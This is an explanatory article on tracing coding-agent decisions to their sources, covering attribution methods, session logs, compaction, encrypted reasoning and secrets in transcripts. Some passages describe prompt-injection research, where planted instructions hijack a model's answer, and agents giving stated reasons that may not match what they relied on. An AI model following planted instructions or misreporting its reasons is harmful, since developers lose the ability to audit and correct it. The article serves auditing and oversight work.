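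In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found something similar in Claude Code. Their most aggressive setup removed 38% of the tokens in tool output but raised the bill by 7%.

GitHub went on to test which kinds of output the agent could spare. The version it shipped treats them differently:

- Source code, diffs and the output of arbitrary scripts stay unchanged.
- Search results get a more compact layout, but none of them disappear.
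- Repetitive output from installing, building, testing and checking code gets shorter, if the saving is large enough.

An early version also compressed diffs, but GitHub removed that step after agents reopened the originals. With the final rules, agents hardly ever opened the saved full output, and GitHub detected no significant drop in task success.

A repeated command at least appears in the session log, so it is worse if the model doesn't notice that its text is incomplete or altered. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) gives an example in which a model working from compressed code rewrote a line that doesn't exist in the actual file. Weinberger and Hozez describe a tool that condensed search results before a second command counted the lines. The count was wrong, and no error message appeared. As with truncated output, a developer who ran the same search again wouldn't see what had misled the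 agent.

### What a reviewer can skip

People may be able to skip much of the text in an agent's context window, because some of it repeats other text and some comes from searches that led nowhere or builds that succeeded. Judging by GitHub's rules, the closest thing here to a reading guide, repetitive build output is safer to skim than source code or diffs. But those rules apply to types of output, and the one line that matters in a particular run may be in the middle of a build log.

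Average solve rates are even less useful for judging a particular run. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 267 of the 500 tasks with everything kept and 274 with masking. Because Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two versions task by task, the width of their confidence interval can be used to estimate how many tasks had different outcomes. It implies about 59, of which the masked agent solved roughly 33 and the agent with the full context solved the other 26. Many of these differences must be chance, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. For any one of the 26, the averages can't show whether the masked agent failed because it could no longer see a file it had read earlier or would have failed anyway.

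Yang and colleagues found that 12% of tool-result tokens were provably out of date because the agent had later edited the file or rerun the command. These tokens seem the safest to remove from the context window, but a reviewer should probably start by reading some of them. A file that the agent read and then edited is among the most likely to have shaped the edit, and the old copy shows what the agent had in its context when it made the change. Testing whether the agent relied on that copy for a particular decision requires removing it before the decision instead of ten steps later.

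## Tracing one decision back to what the agent read

Suppose an agent writes `timeout = 30` into a program, and the developer wants to know where the 30 came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this problem context attribution and distinguished the parts of the context that support an output from the parts that caused it. The two differ if, for example, the agent misread a line that gives 300 seconds, because that line caused the 30 but nothing in the context supports it.

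A developer can check whether the agent read the 30-second value by searching the session log for "30", which takes seconds and is often enough. A match doesn't prove that the agent used what it read, though, because 30 seconds is a common default that the model could have produced from its training alone. To establish the cause, someone has to compare what the agent does with and without the matching text in its context.

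### Deleting one source at a time

The simplest comparison deletes one source, such as the contents of a file, and measures how much less likely the same output becomes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability p of the whole output. The score of source i is

log p(output | full context) − log p(output | context without source i)

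With natural logarithms, a score of 0 means the deletion made no difference, and a score of 0.69 means it halved the probability.

Now suppose the agent read two files, `config.yaml` and `README.md`, and both give a timeout of 30 seconds. The probabilities here are invented.

| Context | Probability of writing 30 | Score of the deleted text |
|---|---|---|
| Both files | 0.95 | |
| Without `config.yaml` | 0.94 | 0.01 |
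| Without `README.md` | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Without either file | 0.10 | 2.25 |

Each file scores almost nothing on its own. A developer who saw only those two scores would conclude that the 30 came from the model's training, but deleting both files cuts its probability from 95% to 10%. The definition of reliance used so far has the same problem. The agent would have written 30 with either file alone, so by that definition it relied on neither file, although it did rely on the pair. If 30 is out of date and the developer corrects only `config.yaml`, the agent now has two conflicting values and may still pick the old one.

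Duplicates like this are common in coding sessions, where the same value can appear in a source file, a search hit, a test's output and the agent's own comments. Testing every combination of sources would find all the duplicates, but n sources have 2ⁿ combinations, so ten tool results have 1,024. The agent took about 46 steps per task in Zeng and colleagues' uncompressed benchmark runs, and 46 tool results have about 70 trillion combinations.

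Testing only single deletions and pairs is more realistic. But 46 tool results form 1,035 pairs, and with a context of about 47,000 tokens, testing every pair to explain one decision would take nearly 49 million input tokens without caching. These tests would still miss a value that appeared in three places.

To use the formula, the developer also needs the probability of a particular output. If the model's provider doesn't supply it, the developer has to estimate it by repeating the call and counting how often the agent writes 30. Ten calls with both files and ten with neither would easily reveal a drop from 0.95 to 0.10. The developer would need about 8,000 calls of each kind to distinguish 0.95 from 0.94 reliably. Counting is therefore good enough for large effects, which a developer is most likely to care about.

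### Many random deletions

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes sources at random instead of testing every combination. In each trial, each source has an equal chance of being kept or dropped, and ContextCite records how likely the language model still is to produce the original output. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log odds of this probability, log(p / (1 − p)), from which sources were present. Each source's weight in the linear model is its score. Only a handful of sources usually matter for any one statement, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which makes a small number of trials enough. One example used 32 trials for a context of 98 sentences.

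Random deletion handles the two timeout files much better than single deletion. In half of the trials without `config.yaml`, `README.md` is missing too, so the linear model can show that the files matter. The table compares random deletion with single deletion and with two methods described below. The table also includes a third file that has no effect on the output, and it leaves out the push towards zero.

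| Method | `config.yaml`, read first | `README.md`, read second | Irrelevant file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one source | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Random deletions and a linear model | 2.49 | 2.65 | 0 |
| Add sources in the order the agent read them | 2.23 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Keep only this source | −0.02 | −0.01 | −2.25 |

The linear model flags both files, which is what the developer needs to know, but it gets the details wrong. It predicts a 26% chance of writing 30 with neither file, when the true figure is 10%, because it can't represent that the second copy adds almost nothing. More copies make the sources harder to detect. If five sources contained the 30, all five would be missing in only one of 32 random trials on average, and the method could easily overlook them.

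Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries of news articles and on questions about Wikipedia pages and other documents, using two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 trials, it did at least as well as deleting each sentence in turn, and for long documents it took a fraction of the computation. They also planted instructions in the context to hijack the model's answer. When the hijacking worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for security because a planted instruction is usually a single passage with a large effect.

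The code is public, so a developer who runs an open model could use it to explain a single reply, treating each tool result as one source. However, each of these tests used a single question and answer. A coding agent produces dozens of outputs in a row, and each becomes part of the context for the next.

### When the decision comes many steps later

Later text in a coding session often exists only because of earlier text, so a developer who wants to test how an early source affected a decision must choose between two imperfect experiments. They can delete the source from the recorded context and keep everything after it, or delete the source and let the agent continue from that point.

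In the refund example from earlier sections, the agent opens an outdated policy at step 3 and writes its 30-day limit into the code at step 6. Suppose it also writes the limit into an email to customers at step 10. Deleting the policy from the recorded context at step 10 would probably change the email little, because the code from step 6 still contains the limit. The policy's score would be close to zero even though it was the source of the email's mistake.

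If the experimenter deletes the policy right after step 3 and lets the agent continue, the agent might open the same file again, find the current policy instead, or never write an email. A different outcome would show that the document affected the run, but not how it affected the email. Two runs from the same starting point also differ by chance, so the experimenter needs several runs with the document and several without it.

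*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) shows that an agent can keep to a decision even after the text that first stated it is removed. The researchers took a coding session in which the agent had decided, in its reasoning, to intercept the function that copies text to the clipboard. They removed the reasoning and had the agent continue. It kept to the same plan in 40 of 70 runs, and in 34 of those it stated the plan without first looking anything up. The remaining text still contained evidence of the decision, such as a sentence about checking how two components were connected, and searches that made sense only if the agent had that plan in mind. An attribution method that deleted only the reasoning would have underestimated the reasoning's importance in many of these runs.

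Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use the order of the session instead of fighting it. Their method starts with an empty history and adds the recorded pieces one by one, measuring each time how much more likely the final action becomes. The score of piece i is

log p(action | pieces 1 to i) − log p(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

In the timeout example, this gives nearly all the credit to `config.yaml` only because the agent read it first. That correctly shows a developer where the value entered the session, but it is a poor guide to which files to correct.

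After finding the most influential pieces, the method looks for the most influential sentences inside them. It scores each sentence by adding the loss from deleting it to the change from keeping only that sentence. The second measure helps when the same information appears more than once. In the timeout example, the probability stays close to 0.95 with either relevant file alone but falls to 0.10 with only the irrelevant file.

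Qian and colleagues tested this on eight runs of an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B. For 94% of the influential pieces, all five human annotators had also picked the top-ranked sentence. Two other methods, deleting one sentence at a time and ContextCite, each reached 81%. With only eight runs, the gap is about two pieces. The annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have mattered, so the test measures agreement with human judgement, not what the model would have done without those sentences.

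*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two basic approaches on a much larger benchmark of 1,351 agent runs, each annotated with one main cause. In 409 runs where the agent did what the user wanted, adding pieces in order ranked the annotated cause first 62% of the time, compared with 37% for deleting one piece at a time. Deletion did better on unsafe actions. In the two larger sets of those, it found the cause about 60% of the time, compared with 31% to 35% for adding in order.

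Duplicates may well explain part of this reversal. Agents often restate the user's request as they work, so deleting the original changes little, whereas a malicious instruction tends to appear only once. But language models produced most of the annotations, with human review, and these too record which cause seems right to a reader. The runs were also short. Those in which the agent did what the user wanted averaged fewer than seven pieces, and the longest run of any kind had 97. The median coding run in Kumar and Pandey's collection had at least 60 steps, each with a tool call and a result.

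A developer can run a cruder version of the deletion experiment with any agent, including one built on a closed model. They restore the code to its state before the change, edit or remove the suspected file, and send the same request several times. Editing is often more informative than deleting. If the developer changes the timeout to 45 in both files and the agent now writes 45, the files determined the value. If the agent still writes 30, the value came from somewhere else. At the average of 4.3 minutes per turn in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, ten repetitions would take about 43 minutes of the agent's time and hardly any of the developer's, which is too much for routine review but reasonable for a serious bug.

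### Attention and internal activations

Deletion doesn't require access to the model's internals. With that access, one can also read the model's attention weights. Current language models contain hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small components that each assign weights to the earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. Running the model already produces these weights, but they don't necessarily show what the model used.

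Attention weights are an unreliable record of what the agent relied on. In the ContextCite experiments, averaging the weights over all heads worked almost as well as random deletions for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. A developer who tried this on a new model would have to run deletion experiments anyway to find out which of the two it resembled.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) found that some attention heads are much more informative than others. One head concentrated on the numbers that a model's answer had quoted from the context, while others concentrated on seemingly unrelated words. The paper's method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head. To score a source, it multiplies the source's attention weight from each head by that head's coefficient and adds up the results. Learning the coefficients takes 32 deletion experiments on each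 of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 passes through the model. After that, explaining a new output takes less than half as long as one pass. AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from many new deletion experiments, even for a model where simply averaging the heads' attention weights failed.

AT2 seems to be the best case for using attention as evidence, and it works because deletions have shown which attention heads to trust. It requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on Claude or GPT models. The tests used ordinary documents and models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

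AttnCompress, a context compression method by Zeng and colleagues, doesn't need access to the attention of the agent's own model because it uses a different model's attention. It divides tool results into blocks of related lines, then feeds the session to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each block's score is the average attention its tokens receive from the final token, which marks the start of the model's next reply. AttnCompress keeps the highest-scoring blocks, up to 20% of the tokens, and drops the rest. It repeats the scoring as the agent works, so a dropped block can return.

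This works fairly well as compression. On 100 tasks, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42 with blocks chosen by attention and 35 with blocks chosen at random, though even that difference could be partly due to chance.

These scores are weak evidence of what the agent relied on. They come from another model, and Zeng and colleagues found only partial agreement when they compared Qwen3-4B's scores with the attention of Qwen3-Coder-30B. The rank correlation was 0.63, and the top fifth of blocks overlapped by 65%. If a tool highlighted those blocks for a developer, about a third of them would fall outside the top fifth by the agent's own attention. Another of their agents used Gemini-3-Flash, a closed model whose attention they could not inspect.

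The scores also measure attention just before the reply begins, so they can't distinguish between the many decisions a reply may contain. They don't seem to depend much on what the model has worked out, since taking attention from the small model's first, middle or last layer gave 41, 43 and 42 solved tasks. The comparison with Qwen3-Coder-30B used that model's attention as the reference, but attention is an uncertain guide to what a model relies on.

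Looking further inside the model is even less practical at present. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) traces outputs to individual attention heads and neurons, using thousands of backward passes, which are computations that run from the output back through the model. The test tasks include making a verb agree with its subject and adding up hours or weekdays, and their prompts are tiny compared with the context of a coding session. The method also identifies which part of the model produced an output, whereas a developer wants to know which file led to it.

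Memory is another obstacle. Qian and colleagues also tried scoring sentences by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input token. This ran out of memory on their longer cases, even though all of their runs were demonstrations with only a handful of steps. Developers can't use these methods to check a commercial coding agent today.

### Asking a model for the reason

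Most developers who want to know why an agent did something will ask it afterward or read the reasoning it wrote before it acted. Both can be useful, but they should be considered separately because only the earlier reasoning was in the agent's context when it acted.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests whether an agent's written reasoning affects what it does. The agents run on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and issue commands that move log files, one of which is locked. The researchers built pairs of histories that differ in which file is locked, then gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history. The agents' choice of file changed with the reasoning.

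Reasoning also helped when the lock changed partway through. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the outdated information. In 17 pairs it moved the file that was now locked, and in four it moved the unlocked one. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in four pairs and the unlocked one in 37.

So the reasoning affected the action, at least for these models and this task, and a mistake that a reviewer finds in the reasoning probably did too. But the experiment doesn't test whether the reasoning correctly names its sources. An agent could write "the config file sets the timeout to 30" when it would have written the same number without opening any file.

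*TRACE* (2026) describes a tool built on the assumption that this second link holds. To find the cause of a bad answer, a language model reads the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results backwards from the final response. The paper calls the reasoning the key signal, since phrases such as "According to the KB" (the knowledge base) name the source of each decision. This is a sensible way to find a likely cause to check first, but it will miss any source that affected the agent and that the agent didn't mention. In the timeout example, it would probably find only one of the two files.

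Sources that the agent never had to open, such as a repository's instruction file, are especially easy to miss. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines what happens when that file no longer matches the code. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" may once have described what the code did, but it is worded as an instruction. After the code changes, agents tend to keep following the line, even when the code they have just read does something else.

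The paper attributes this partly to how the harness delivers the instruction file and the code. Claude Code puts `CLAUDE.md` into a message right after the system prompt, with a preface telling the model that these instructions override its default behaviour. Codex also labels the contents of `AGENTS.md` as instructions. The code arrives only as a tool result. A developer who searches the files the agent opened for the cause of an odd edit would therefore be looking in the wrong place. This is one of the easier cases to test, because the developer can delete the line from the instruction file and send the request again.

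A developer can also check the agent's stated reasons against the log, if the log contains readable reasoning. If the agent cites a file, the log shows whether it opened that file before the decision and whether the text it received contained the value. This can prove a stated reason false, but a reason that passes the check may still be wrong, since the agent may have read the value in that file and relied on something else.

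Asking the model afterwards why it did something adds another source of error, because it has to work out the reason from the log like any other reader. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark contains questions about customer-service and office agents, such as which policy justified a cancellation or where a reservation number came from. The models had to pick the annotated source from a history of around 40 pieces.

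| Who looked for the source | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three small open models combined | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% |

GPT-4.1 was the agent in all of these runs, but it was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at tracing the agent's actions. This fits the idea that a model has no special access to its past reasons, although the prompt presented the run as a record to analyse and did not ask GPT-4.1 to recall anything.

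The best system doesn't use the acting model. For each question, it compares the action with an alternative that leaves out the detail the question is about, then uses gradients in the three small models to find the pieces of history that most affect the choice between the two. It also gives more weight to text that resembles the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per model, compared with 41 to 64 forward passes for the deletion methods tested on the same models. When the three models give different results, another language model chooses among their top candidates.

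Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues say their traces describe the visible history and are not causal claims about the acting model. In a separate test with open models, some small models ranked the annotated sources better than the acting model's own gradients did. If the benchmark measured what the acting model relied on, that model's own gradients should have an advantage, so high scores probably reflect finding the source that makes sense to a careful reader.

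That is still useful, because the plausible source for a number is usually the right one. The researchers had not yet released their code, but a developer can already ask a second model about a session log. The answer will be wrong often enough that the developer needs to check it against the log, which is quick if the model has to name the step.

The question should also be specific. When the researchers removed the parameter's name from their questions, the rankings got much worse. The average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the correct source always comes first, fell from 0.52 to 0.23. "Where did the timeout of 30 come from?" is probably a better question than "Why did you make this change?"

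### CodeTracer: finding the step that went wrong

A developer whose agent has failed may not know which decision to trace and may first need to find where the run went wrong. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this and tests it on coding agents, which makes it the closest of these methods to a developer's actual work.

CodeTracer has three stages. The first converts logs from different harnesses into a common format, writing a new parser for any unfamiliar log format. The second arranges the steps as a tree. Steps that only gather information, such as opening a file, stay on the same level, while a step that changes the code or the environment starts a new branch. Each step gets a short summary. In the third stage, a language model uses the tree as a table of contents, opens the steps that look suspicious, and returns a list of faulty steps with supporting evidence.

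To test it, the researchers collected runs from four harnesses and five models and labelled the faulty steps by hand. For each failed run, they started at the failing test, found the step that had produced the error, and worked back through the decisions that led to it until they reached the earliest one responsible. Two annotators independently labelled 15% of the runs, and their agreement on that decision was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

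The test compared CodeTracer with a language model that read the raw log, and with a lightweight version of CodeTracer that standardises the log but doesn't build the tree. Precision is the share of steps on the list that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that the list included.

| Method | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.6% | 15.8% |
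| Raw log | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 21.5% |
| Raw log | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Lightweight version | Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.5% | 26.2% |
| Lightweight version | GPT-5 | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| Lightweight version | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.1% | 21.0% |
| CodeTracer | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 54.9% |
| CodeTracer | GPT-5 | 45.0% | 51.5% |
| CodeTracer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.2% | 49.6% |

CodeTracer with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest recall, about 55%, with a precision of about 40%. At these rates, if a run had ten faulty steps, CodeTracer would list about 14 steps, five or six of them faulty. GPT-5 had the best precision and the best balance of precision and recall. On the hardest tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell to 47% and its precision to 33%.

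All three models are from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. The more important finding is probably that the tree helps. With Claude Sonnet 4, CodeTracer used 57,000 tokens per run, compared with 105,000 for the raw log, and found more than three times the share of faulty steps. The tree may also help developers, who likewise have to find a few important steps among dozens of routine ones.

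Li and colleagues also gave the agents the diagnoses as hints for retrying the failed tasks, and all five models solved more of them. This suggests the lists point to real problems, even though more than half of the listed steps weren't labelled as faulty.

CodeTracer's code is public, and the researchers have applied it to Claude Code's logs, so a developer could try it on a failed session today. It finds the faulty step, which may come some steps after the agent read the text that caused the mistake. If the agent edited the wrong function, CodeTracer may flag the edit without identifying the misleading comment the agent read three steps earlier. The developer then has to read the tool results just before the flagged step.

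CodeTracer also needs a failure to start from. In the refund example every test passes, so there is nothing to trace until someone notices that customers are getting refunds after 14 days. A developer can then follow the annotators' procedure by hand. The developer finds the edit at step 6 that introduced the 30-day limit, searches the earlier tool results for "30", and finds `refunds-2023.md` at step 3.

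## Session records and what they leave out

In the refund example, nobody may notice the wrong limit until months after the agent read `refunds-2023.md`. The developer can then trace the mistake only if the log still exists and contains the tool results. Claude Code keeps its logs on the developer's machine and deletes them after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. Several newer tools store a record alongside the code instead.

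### Logs attached to commits

In March 2026, GitHub began linking every commit (a saved set of code changes) made by Copilot's cloud agent to the agent's session log. The permanent link appears in the commit message. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, reviewers can use it to find out why Copilot made a change, during code review or in a later audit.

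GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says the log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, but doesn't specify how much of each tool's output the log keeps. Anyone with repository access can open the log. Users can archive it but not delete it. Copilot sessions on a developer's own machine are private by default. If the developer shares one, colleagues can see the prompts, responses and file changes, a list that doesn't include the files the agent read.

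Copilot also builds a searchable index of local sessions. According to Microsoft's *Query session history with chronicle*, the index holds up to 1,000 characters of each user message, up to 5,000 of each reply, and the paths of files that the agent's tools read or changed. The paths are close to a list of file names that a developer could scan in seconds, but the index doesn't include the files' contents.

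Entire, a program that developers install alongside their agent, keeps much more. It saves session transcripts in the project's Git repository and adds an identifier to the commit message so that people can find them. The transcripts include the text that tools returned, which also appears in the dataset that Baumann and colleagues built from public Entire logs. Entire's *Security & Privacy* warns that anyone who can read the repository can read the transcripts, so a public project's transcripts are public too. By default, Entire uploads them whenever the developer uploads code.

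*Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa et al., 2026) presents an open-source VS Code tool that links each line of agent-written code to the conversation behind it. Clicking a line shows the prompt that led to the change, any planning prompts before it, and the agent's replies. The tool stores this history in the repository, so colleagues who download the branch see it too. With Claude Code and Codex, it takes the prompts from the agent's transcript and the reply from the end of the turn, but leaves out the tool results.

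A developer who clicked the line with the 30-day limit would therefore see who had asked for what, but would learn about `refunds-2023.md` only if the agent had mentioned it. Tracybot is meant to preserve the developer's intent, and it may well do that. In a survey, 21 of 24 participants rated its format at least four out of six for representing intent clearly, though they had seen only screenshots.

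| Record | What it keeps | Who can open it | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent's log | Reasoning and tool use | Anyone with access to the repository | Amount not specified |
| Entire | Session transcripts, minus the secrets it detects | Anyone who can read the repository | Yes |
| Tracybot | Prompts, replies and code changes | Anyone who can read the repository | No |
| Claude Code's and Codex's own logs | Messages, tool calls and encrypted reasoning | The developer | Yes |

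### Encrypted reasoning

Even a log with every tool result may not show the model's full reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex store tool results as plain text but encrypt the model's reasoning. In Bolin's example from Codex, the model runs a command that prints `README.md`. The data for this step include the command and the file's text, but the reasoning appears only as a short readable summary and a long encrypted string. Codex sends the string back on the next call, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it, so the model can use reasoning that the developer can't read.

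In Zhu and colleagues' Codex sessions, hidden reasoning made up 41% of the tokens that the models wrote (36.8 million of 90.1 million). A reviewer can still tell what the agent read, but can check the agent's reasons against the files only where the agent stated them in a summary or a message.

Some logs do seem to contain readable reasoning. Baumann and colleagues report reasoning traces from more than 6,600 of their almost 18,000 sessions. About 69% of their data comes from Claude Code. If the same share holds for sessions, other agents account for only about 5,600 of them, so some of the traces must come from Claude Code. Older versions of Claude Code may have stored reasoning as plain text, or the count may include encrypted traces.

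### Subagents and their summaries

In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent. A subagent normally works from a task description that the main agent writes, without the developer's messages or the files the main agent has read. The main agent receives only the subagent's final message.

Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. The main agent may then work from a summary of summaries. Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring code and planning don't load the project's `CLAUDE.md` at the start, so they can miss a rule that the developer assumes every agent follows.

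Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript, including tool calls and results, in a separate file in the session's folder, according to Anthropic's documentation. Compaction of the main conversation doesn't affect these files, but Claude Code deletes them after the same 30 days. Entire's logs also include subagent transcripts if the agent supports it.

Suppose a subagent had opened `refunds-2023.md` and reported only that customers have 30 days to return a product. A developer who searched the main log for "30" would find this report but not the document, and would have to search the subagent's log next. To test whether the document caused the mistake, the developer would also have to rerun the subagent, because the document was never in the main agent's context window.

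The report may also change slightly before the main agent reads it. If it contains text that looks like a message from Claude Code itself, the harness inserts a backslash or adds a warning line. This is a sensible protection against instructions hidden in files, but it means a reviewer who wants the exact text the main agent received should look in the main log.

### Compaction

Compaction removes text from the main agent's window. Copilot makes an extra model call to write the summary that replaces the older messages. Liu and colleagues found that the median compaction took about 22% of the turn's total time.

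Copilot's compactions clustered at around 50%, 65%, 80% and nearly 100% of the model's context limit, with a median of 66%. The thresholds varied between models and even within a single model, so a developer can't reliably predict when the agent will lose its older context.

Only 7.8% of the Copilot sessions had a compaction, but those sessions accounted for 44.2% of all tokens and 38.9% of tool calls. The 44.2% includes tokens from before the first compaction, so the share from calls with a summarised history is smaller. Most of these sessions had one compaction, and the maximum was 40.

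The median compaction removed 72.8% of the prompt. If a 200,000-token window were compacted when 66% full, the prompt would shrink from 132,000 tokens to about 36,000. If the system prompt, tool definitions and other fixed material take up 15,000 tokens before and after compaction, the conversation shrinks by 82%, from 117,000 tokens to 21,000, and some of those 21,000 are the new summary.

Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of the sessions they studied. The share was 4.5% in Claude Code and 18.4% in Codex, which had a smaller context limit. They inferred compactions from drops in token counts of at least 64,000, so these figures leave out smaller ones. About 86% of the compactions happened while the agent was working through tool calls, when the developer may not have been watching. An agent could read a file at the start of a turn, lose the file's text halfway through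 and finish the edit from a summary before the developer's next message.

A reviewer can find compactions in a Claude Code log by how the next message begins. According to *Claude Code transcript format*, a set of unofficial notes, the first message after a compaction starts with "This session is being continued from a previous conversation". Like other text from the harness, this message appears under the user's role. The summary follows in readable text, so a reviewer can check whether it includes the fact in question.

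Bolin explains that an early version of Codex asked the model for a readable summary when the user typed `/compact`. Codex now automatically calls an OpenAI service that returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's earlier messages stay word for word, while the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning become a single encrypted item.

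After such a compaction, a developer can read the original file in the log but can't see what the encrypted item preserves from it. If that item is available, the developer could send it back with a question such as "What is the refund limit?" and check the answer. A correct answer would be fairly good evidence that the item preserved the number, unless the model could have guessed it or found it in a message that stayed in the window.

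### Rebuilding the window at one moment

The complete log can therefore contain text that the model no longer had when it made a particular decision. Suppose the agent reads the old refund policy at step 3, compaction happens at step 40, and the agent writes an email to customers at step 55. To find out what the email could have been based on, a reviewer would have to:

1. find the last compaction before step 55 and read the summary from step 40;
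2. add the instructions and tool definitions that the harness sends with every call, and any messages that it kept;
3. add the messages, tool calls and tool results from steps 41 to 54, in the shortened form that the model received;
4. check separately the logs of any subagents whose reports are in that text.

If the summary gives a 30-day limit, the document led to the mistake through the summary, even though the document's text was no longer in the window at step 55. If the summary leaves the limit out, the agent may have taken it from the code or guessed it. If the document was correct but the summary has the wrong number, the developer would need to correct the summary or start a new session. A reviewer who only searched the whole log would find the document at step 3 in every case and might stop there.

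Codex also drops smaller amounts of text without a full compaction. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the context shrank from the previous call in 31% of the Codex steps that followed a developer's message, compared with 1.7% in Claude Code. More than half of these reductions were at least 1,000 tokens. The dropped text may be mostly old reasoning, but a log that records only new messages wouldn't show what was removed.

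A program like Context Lens can save each request as the harness sends it, which makes most of this work unnecessary. The reviewer can then open the request for step 55 and read everything in the context window except any encrypted items.

### Tool results that only the model can read

Two research projects from 2026 shorten tool results into a form that a model can use but a person can't read. A language model converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. These projects combine the content of many tokens into fewer vectors, called soft tokens, which don't correspond to any words.

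Zou and colleagues trained a system that replaces every 16 or so tokens of an old tool result with one soft token. The latest three tool results and everything the agent writes stay as text. With Qwen3-4B, the system cut the average context per call by 43%, and the agent solved 12.1% of the tasks, about as many as with masking. With SWE-Master-4B, it cut the context by 57%, and the agent solved 21.8%, about four points more than with masking but almost six points less than with everything kept.

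Soft tokens can save much less input over a whole run than they do per call. Qwen3-4B averaged 61 calls with soft tokens and 38 without them, so its total input fell by only 8%.

A method from He and colleagues needs no extra training. The model's early layers read the full text of a new tool result. If the model's internal memory already captures part of that text, the method merges the corresponding vectors before the later layers process them. It keeps the identifiers and numbers it recognises separate, because a single wrong character in a file path can make a command fail. The method reduced attention computation by up to 60%, with success rates close to or above those of the unmodified model. It works only with models of a certain design, and most of the tests weren't about programming.

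With both methods, the harness can still log the original tool results, since it has them before the model compresses them. A reviewer would see the complete refund policy and everything the agent wrote about it. A deletion experiment would still work, because the experimenter can remove the document before compression and run the agent again.

But the log would no longer show which details the model could recover. Zou and colleagues note that their compression doesn't guarantee word-for-word reconstruction, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may miss some exact values. The model might retain the fact that a refund limit exists but give the wrong number, while the log shows the correct number in what looks like the model's context. Masking is easier to review in this respect because the placeholder marks exactly which text the model no longer has.

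Codex users may already be in a similar position. Bolin writes that OpenAI's encrypted item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. This could mean vectors or just encrypted text, but a reviewer can't read the item in either case.

### Secrets, privacy and volume

A log of everything the agent read also includes things nobody meant to store. Claude Code's transcripts are plain text, and Anthropic warns that anything passing through a tool ends up in them. If the agent opens a `.env` file, where programs often keep passwords, the log will contain those passwords. Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* reports that Anthropic suggests keeping transcripts for a shorter time or turning them off. Both options also remove evidence a reviewer would need.

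The risk grows when the log leaves the developer's machine. Entire tries to remove secrets before it saves a transcript, but describes this as "a safety net rather than a guarantee". One of its rules removes strings of letters and digits whose entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is above 4.5 bits per character. If Entire uses the usual method of calculating entropy from the string's own characters, a string of n characters can have at most log₂ n bits per character, so the rule can't remove strings shorter than 23 characters. Other rules match known key formats and labels such as `DB_PASSWORD`, but a random 16-character password in an ordinary sentence would probably stay in the transcript.

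Entire doesn't remove email addresses and phone numbers unless the user asks it to, and it never edits images, so a screenshot of a customer's account would go into the repository unchanged. An optional model detects names and other personal data, but it works only with an older storage format that new projects don't use by default. Users can reduce the exposure by keeping transcripts in a separate private repository.

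Users can't delete Copilot's cloud sessions. The permanent link to a session is useful to someone investigating a bug a year later, but if a password gets into the log, the owner should change that password immediately.

Developers also have reason to worry about their own privacy. A full log records their false starts, questions and how quickly they work. Some participants in the study by Albu and colleagues warned that companies could use such records to monitor staff. GitHub's audit log for companies omits prompts from local sessions, but a company can set up its own system to collect them. The data published by Zhu and colleagues also doesn't show what the agents read, for privacy reasons.

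Complete session records need not take much storage. Zhu and colleagues' sessions contained about 617 million tokens of new text and model output. At four characters per token, that is roughly 2.5 gigabytes for 43 people over about eight months. This would fit on any laptop, though it would be a lot to add to a Git repository. Storing the full input of every call, including repeated text, would take about 220 gigabytes. A harness could avoid the repetition by saving each piece of text once and recording which pieces it sent with each call. Reviewers could then reconstruct any readable window exactly from records little larger than an ordinary log.

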